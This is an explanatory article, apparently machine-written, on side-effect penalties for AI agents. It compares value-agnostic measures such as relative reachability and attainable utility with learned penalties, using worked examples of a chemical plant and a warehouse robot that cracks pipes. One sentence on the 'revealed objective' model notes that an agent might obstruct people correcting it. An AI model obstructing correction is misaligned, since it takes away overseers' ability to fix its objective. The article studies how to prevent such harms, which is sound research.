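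Krakovna went further in 2021, telling AXRP that a measure that is both value-agnostic and useful is probably impossible, a point she credited to Shah. She mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the spill may matter a great deal if the water is special in some way, and the measure would need information about people's preferences to treat the two cases differently. Krakovna wasn't sure how much she liked the example but agreed with its conclusion.

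She didn't think this made impact measures pointless. Preferences could enter through the representation on which the designer defines the measure, or through the weights on the options that the agent might lose. The two counts of the vase show that preferences enter through the representation whether or not anyone intends it. The gridworlds' designers, for example, recorded boxes, vases and people but left out dust and air. Relative reachability used no human values in those tests, but the states it averaged over reflected a human judgement about what was worth recording.

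In the earlier discussion with Turner, Krakovna suggested asking whether designing the measure is easier than learning human values in general. One possibility was a set of auxiliary goals that covers a broad sample of what people care about and relies on generalization for the rest. She also told AXRP that keeping low impact as a separate part of the reward might make the whole reward easier to interpret, even if designers fit that part to human preferences.

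### Waste measured by mass

In the cases so far, a poor description has made the penalty too weak or ranked harms in the wrong order. The penalty can also lead an agent to cause harm it might otherwise have avoided, as in an example from Lindner and colleagues. An AI system controls a chemical plant and earns reward in proportion to production. It can choose among several reactions, each with different waste products. The designers add a penalty for the mass of waste the plant releases, compared with a baseline in which the plant stands idle.

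Suppose one reaction releases 10 kilograms of a toxic solvent and another releases 50 kilograms of oxygen, with equal production:

| Plan | Production reward | Waste | Total with λ = 1 | Total with λ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic reaction | 100 | 10 kg | 90 | −20 |
| Oxygen reaction | 100 | 50 kg | 50 | −500 |
| Stand idle | 0 | 0 kg | 0 | 0 |

Without the penalty, the system has no reason to prefer either reaction. With any λ between 0 and 10 it chooses the toxic one, and above 10 it shuts the plant down. No value of λ makes it choose the reaction that produces oxygen. Lindner and colleagues make the same point about λ in general terms, and add that such a penalty also discourages unexpected benefits, such as a cheap way for the plant to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

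Mass is a much cruder measure than relative reachability or attainable utility, so the example doesn't prove that those would lead to the same choice. Attainable utility lets designers include goals that are sensitive to toxicity. But Lindner and colleagues point out that the designers would then have to specify which effects are valuable or harmful across all possible states, and could make mistakes. Random goals avoid that work but don't guarantee that a toxic release changes attainable values more than a harmless one.

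A penalty that merely fails to register a kind of damage makes the agent no more likely to cause it than having no penalty would, as long as the penalty treats all the agent's other options alike. But as the example shows, a penalty that registers harmless effects more strongly than harmful ones can push the agent towards the harm. Checking the agent's behaviour when the penalty is high might not reveal this. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty could prompt the system to ask a person for feedback, but with a threshold of 20 kilograms, the plant would ask about the oxygen and release the solvent without asking.

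## Running a value-agnostic penalty beside a learned one

A value-agnostic penalty can discourage the change that a task requires, and a learned penalty is zero for damage that nobody has mentioned. A designer can run both and hope that each makes up for the other's weakness. Krakovna and colleagues suggested something similar in 2018. They doubted that an agent could reliably learn a general rule against side effects from human oversight alone, since that depends on how varied the supervised situations are. They expected a built-in penalty to be more robust and thought it could also reduce the human input needed.

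### Adding the two penalties

The simplest combination is a sum with separate weights:

total = r − w_L · P_L − w_A · P_A

where r is the task reward, P_L the learned penalty and P_A the value-agnostic one.

Suppose the warehouse robot earns 1 for opening a sealed crate. Its supervisors have told it that opening crates is fine, so P_L is zero, but the robot can't reseal a crate afterwards. It can also take a shortcut that saves time worth 0.1 but cracks a visible pipe, which no supervisor has mentioned. The state records only whether the crate is sealed and whether the pipe is whole, which makes four combinations. Opening the crate makes two of them unreachable, so the relative reachability penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. Cracking the pipe too makes three unreachable, which raises the penalty to 0.75.

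| Plan | r | P_L | P_A | Total, w_A = 0.2 | Total, w_A = 1 | Total, w_A = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open the crate, spare the pipe | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Open the crate, crack the pipe | 1.1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.35 | −1.15 |

The robot cracks the pipe at the lowest w_A and leaves the crate shut at the highest. It does what people want only if w_A lies between 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 and 1/0.5 = 2. Changing w_L makes no difference, because P_L is zero for every plan.

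The useful range of w_A can also disappear. If the same job, still worth 1 in total, requires opening three crates, the required changes alone give a penalty of 7/8, and cracking the pipe adds only 1/16. The agent then cracks the pipe at any w_A below about 1.17 and does nothing at any higher value. The more irreversible changes the supervisors permit, the smaller the penalty relative reachability adds for one they never considered.

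Shah and colleagues directly compared the two kinds of penalty in their test with the vase and the toy train, and each kind did better in one of the two rooms. They ran the methods separately, so the test doesn't show how well a sum of the two penalties would do.

### Using the agnostic penalty as a first guess

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed using the value-agnostic reward "as a prior for the learned reward function". A prior is an estimate that the agent holds before it receives any evidence and then adjusts. They give no formula, but a simple version for a single kind of change would be

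penalty = (k · P_A + n · m) / (k + n)

where n is the number of human answers about that change, m is the average penalty people gave it, and k is the number of answers that the first guess counts for.

With k = 4, opening a crate starts with a penalty of 0.5. After twelve answers that it is harmless, the penalty falls to (4 × 0.5 + 12 × 0)/16 = 0.125. There have been no answers about cracking the pipe, so it keeps its extra 0.25. The useful range for w_A now extends from 0.4 to 8, because feedback has lowered the crate penalty that hindered the task without lowering the penalty that protects the pipe.

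This works only if the answers about crates affect only the penalty for crates. A neural network generalizes, so if it treats an opened crate and a cracked pipe as similar, approval of the first will lower the penalty for the second. With a large k, people have to approve a welcome change many times before the robot makes it freely, but with a small k, a single careless approval removes most of the protection. Lindner and colleagues similarly describe the weight of an impact penalty as controlling how far the agent's final estimate may move from its prior.

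Krakovna and colleagues compare their approach with inverse reward design, an earlier method that also allows for gaps in what designers have specified. Under that method, the agent considers every reward function that fits the one it received in its training environment, and acts cautiously where they differ. This can keep it away from unfamiliar benefits as well as unfamiliar harms. In the 2018 paper, they add that the method assumes the reward was right for the training environment, so it would not protect a pipe the designers forgot if it was already there in training.

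### Learning the weights inside the measure

Human feedback can also change the value-agnostic measure itself. Relative reachability weights all states equally, although people care much more about being able to reach some states than others. The 2018 paper suggests learning a weight for each state from human feedback, and the 2020 paper suggests learning which future tasks are likely.

In the crate example, supervisors who will never need a sealed crate again could give zero weight to the states with a sealed crate and split the full weight between the two states with an open crate. Opening the crate then has no penalty, and cracking the pipe has a penalty of 0.5. Any w_A above 0.2 produces the careful plan, whether there are three crates or thirty.

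Naiff and Goel argue that impact may be easier to learn than values because people who disagree about whether a change is good may still agree that it is large. In their example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have judged the invasion of Poland impactful. A cautious system could use the highest impact rating that anyone gives, since overestimating impact would reduce performance somewhat but would not make the agent less safe. They leave open whether an agent can infer such a measure from human data.

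Turner's concern that an impact measure built on value learning could fail if the value learning does applies here. Writing as TurnTrout in 2018, he added that a reliable measure of good and bad change would amount to a full solution to alignment, since designers could have the agent maximize good change. In the crate example, if feedback mistakenly gives no weight to states with a whole pipe, no value of w_A will protect the pipe. A designer could limit this risk by averaging the learned weights with equal ones, so that feedback can lower a state's weight but never to zero.

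### Asking a person when the penalty is high

Lindner and colleagues suggest asking for feedback when the impact penalty is high, which could help particularly when the task reward and the penalty conflict. With a threshold of 0.2, the robot would stop before opening the crate and again before cracking the pipe. The supervisor could permit one and forbid the other, so nobody would have to find a penalty weight that gets both right.

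The threshold needs care for the same reason as the weight. If the robot reaches the pipe after opening three crates, the crack adds only 0.0625 and the robot doesn't ask.

This signal would complement existing ways of choosing questions. Anand and Saisubramanian group similar states and ask more often about groups where feedback has already revealed side effects. A value-agnostic trigger can direct questions to states where nobody has reported a problem yet.

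### The two pipes missing from the state

All four combinations can protect the pipe that the robot's state records, but the other two pipes are harder to protect. The table covers the case where the crack has no later effect on anything the state records, so the value-agnostic penalty for it is zero.

| Combination | Pipe in the state but not in the learned penalty | Pipe lost by the encoder | Pipe never sensed |
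|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of penalties | P_A discourages the crack | Only P_L can help, from the full image or from conditions such as hard landings | Only P_L can help, from conditions such as hard landings |
| First guess plus feedback | The penalty starts above zero | The crack adds nothing at first, but feedback can raise the penalty for hard landings | Same as for the encoder |
| Learned weights | Feedback can strengthen or weaken the protection | There is no separate state for a whole pipe to weight | Same as for the encoder |
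| Question to a person | The robot asks about the crack | The robot asks only if something else changes, but a person could find the crack in the image | The robot asks only if something else changes, and the person needs another source of information |

For the pipe behind the wall, the learned penalty is instead the fallback for the value-agnostic one, because a supervisor who has seen the damp can penalize hard landings.

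The wording of the question also matters. A robot that asks "may I change this feature?" can only ask about features it has. Asking "may I jump down here?" lets someone who knows about the pipe say no, even if the robot has no feature for it. The robot still needs a reason to ask, such as a jump that also disturbs some boxes.

### When people reveal the objective later

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner et al., 2022) gives a formal reason to combine an estimate of what people want with a value-agnostic term. The researchers compare an agent whose designers will reveal its true objective later to an Uber driver without a passenger, who is better off waiting where they can quickly pick up many likely customers.

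Let R̄(s) be the average reward for state s over all the objectives the designers might have, and let V̄(s) be the average of the best values the agent could achieve for those objectives from s on. If the designers reveal the true objective with probability p at each step, the agent does best before then by maximizing

R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · V̄(s)

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Turner and colleagues treat the agent's ordinary task reward as the designers' estimate of R̄. A learned penalty belongs in the same term, since it is also part of their best current estimate of what people want. V̄ rewards the ability to do other things later. The formula therefore supports running the two together, with the relative weight p/(1 − p) mentioned earlier.

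Suppose an irreversible change would increase the estimated reward R̄ by 0.1 per step but lower V̄ by 2. If the designers reveal the objective after ten steps on average, then p = 0.1 and the loss counts for 0.11 × 2 = 0.22 per step, so the agent should not make the change. If they take a hundred steps on average, then p = 0.01 and the loss counts for only 0.02 per step, so the agent should make it. If the designers never reveal the objective, only R̄ matters. When the agent knows nothing about the objective, every state has the same R̄, so only the ability to pursue later objectives matters.

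The result depends on several assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states, and the agent observes the current one completely.
- The designers reveal the whole objective at once and without error, and the agent can't learn anything about it sooner.
- Revealing the objective doesn't otherwise affect the world.
- The time of the correction doesn't depend on what the agent does.

The last assumption is the least realistic for side effects, because people tend to step in sooner when they notice damage, and an agent might obstruct them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the human is simplistic and that designers will find it hard to specify the distribution of possible objectives. They suggest that existing penalties may be useful because they are fairly insensitive to that distribution.

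The two gridworld tests described earlier gave mixed support, since the AUP penalty helped with most random later objectives in Options but not in Damage. The researchers used small worlds so they could calculate the best policy for each new objective exactly, which would have been impossible in SafeLife.

In this model, an objective is a list with one reward for each state, so no objective can depend on a pipe that is missing from the state. V̄ then includes no value for keeping the water running, and the designers can't later express that goal to the robot. The formal case for the fallback therefore applies to the visible pipe but not to the other two.

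### What optimization does to unlisted features

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how badly things can go when an objective omits some of what people care about. In the paper's model, people value several attributes of the world and want more of each, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. Limited resources prevent the robot from increasing every attribute indefinitely.

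Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the objective mentions only the first two. The total value to the designers is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the attributes start at 3, 4, 6 and 6, and none can fall below zero:

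| Outcome | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Sum of the two listed | Sum of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 19 |
| Optimize the listed two | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Optimize the listed two, hold the others | 3.74 | 3.74 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

The second row illustrates their first theorem. If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every unlisted attribute ends at its minimum, because the robot can improve its score by shifting resources from any unlisted attribute still above its minimum to a listed one.

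Their second theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level. The conditions are that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one unlisted attribute can fall low enough. The result doesn't depend on which attributes the designers list or how the robot optimizes.

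The damage disappears if the robot holds all unlisted attributes constant, as in the third row, and its objective correctly values the listed attributes when the unlisted ones are at their starting levels. Any increase in the robot's objective is then an equal increase in people's utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite relative reachability as early work on this approach but expect a robust version to remain hard to achieve, because the robot would have to protect a "presumably large and unknown set of attributes".

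Relative reachability and AUP also don't meet the proof's requirements, because a large enough reward can outweigh either penalty. If the robot's state omits an attribute, the robot has no value to hold constant, so the proof doesn't cover that attribute.

The paper also supports combining the two approaches. Holding attributes constant improves on the starting state but doesn't reach the best possible outcome. Suppose the designers also rewrite the objective at intervals. Each time, they list the attribute whose increase would now benefit people most for the resources it takes, and the one people would give up most readily. The robot holds the rest constant. In the example, the first objective would list revenue and diversity, moving both to 4.90 and raising the total to 19.8. The next would list quality and well-being, moving both to 5.10 and raising the total to 19.996. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell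 prove that this process converges to the best outcome. The process requires designers who observe every attribute and know how much each one matters, and a robot that does hold the unlisted attributes constant.

The NeurIPS 2020 meta-review calls the results interesting but mentions a concern about how far they apply to current real-world settings. The model does assume that more of one attribute must eventually mean less of another. This assumption fits a limited budget better than it fits a pipe, which the robot can usually avoid damaging by taking a short detour.

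Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that making a fixed objective safe for a very capable agent in a complex environment would require designers to provide an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Each yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit of that information, so a thousand answers can't settle more than a thousand independent questions about side effects.

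In their model, random or simple behaviour is harmless, and catastrophe happens when an agent competently pursues the wrong objective. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. A strong value-agnostic penalty might have a similar effect, since it moves the agent towards inaction without using information about preferences. But it discourages only the changes it measures.

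### Finding the missing variable

None of these combinations adds an omitted variable to the state. Somebody has to notice that the variable is missing before it can be added. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that uses an agent's or a person's mistakes to infer what they can't observe.

For each possible blind spot (a set of features the agent doesn't observe), their model assumes that the agent guesses the missing information, chooses the best action given that guess, and occasionally acts at random. The model then compares how probable the agent's recorded actions would be under each blind spot. Suppose an agent that sees colours would approach a harmful red object 5 percent of the time, while one that mistakes red for green would approach it 95 percent of the time. Two approaches in a row multiply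 the odds that the agent mistakes red for green, rather than seeing colours, by 19² = 361.

The researchers tested this on a 10-by-10 grid with one object, which the agent should collect if it was green and avoid if it was red. The agent could observe the object's position but not its colour. From 100 recorded actions, the model assigned a 70 percent probability to this correct explanation. It was much worse at estimating how often the agent acted at random, and gave the highest probability to 40 percent when the true figure was 10. Allowing for random actions still helped. When the agent acted at random 30 percent of the time but the model assumed almost no randomness, the model wrongly attributed the extra mistakes to further blind spots.

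In a second test, people memorized three recipes and prepared 25 dishes in a mock kitchen where they couldn't tell the salt from the sugar. About 24 percent of their 2,420 recorded actions were errors, but confusion over salt and sugar explained only 7 percentage points of that. The model identified exactly the right pair of ingredients about 30 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for a random guess.

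The method requires an observer who already knows the complete set of relevant features, the best policy and which actions were mistakes. It can reveal that a robot lacks information about pipes only if the observer has thought of pipes. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest combining it with other approaches to flawed representations, including Unhelkar and Shah's earlier method for learning features missing from a model of an agent.

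The three gaps can also be hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. A robot that observes a pipe but has no reason to protect it may act exactly like one that can't observe the pipe, so the model would attribute a blind spot to both. A designer with labelled examples of whole and cracked pipes could distinguish the gaps by training a small network to predict the pipe's condition from the robot's latent features. If the prediction works, the penalty needs fixing. If it works only from the original image, the encoder has lost the information. If it fails from the image as well, the robot probably needs another sensor.

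Two papers concentrate on the first of these repairs. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) identifies which features received too little supervision and asks for demonstrations that target them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to correct the robot's prior and to choose which preferences to ask people about. It assumes a set of candidate features, which designers may write by hand, learn from data or extract from a language model given a description of the task. A language model might well suggest pipes as a feature when no supervisor had thought of them. The robot could then ask about them, but it would still need a way to measure their condition.

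People can sometimes prevent the damage without changing the robot. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022), Saisubramanian and colleagues pair learning from feedback with environment shaping, in which a person alters the surroundings so that the robot's ordinary behaviour does less harm. A thick mat below the step would protect the pipe behind the wall even if the robot had no information about the pipe, as long as someone knew it was there.
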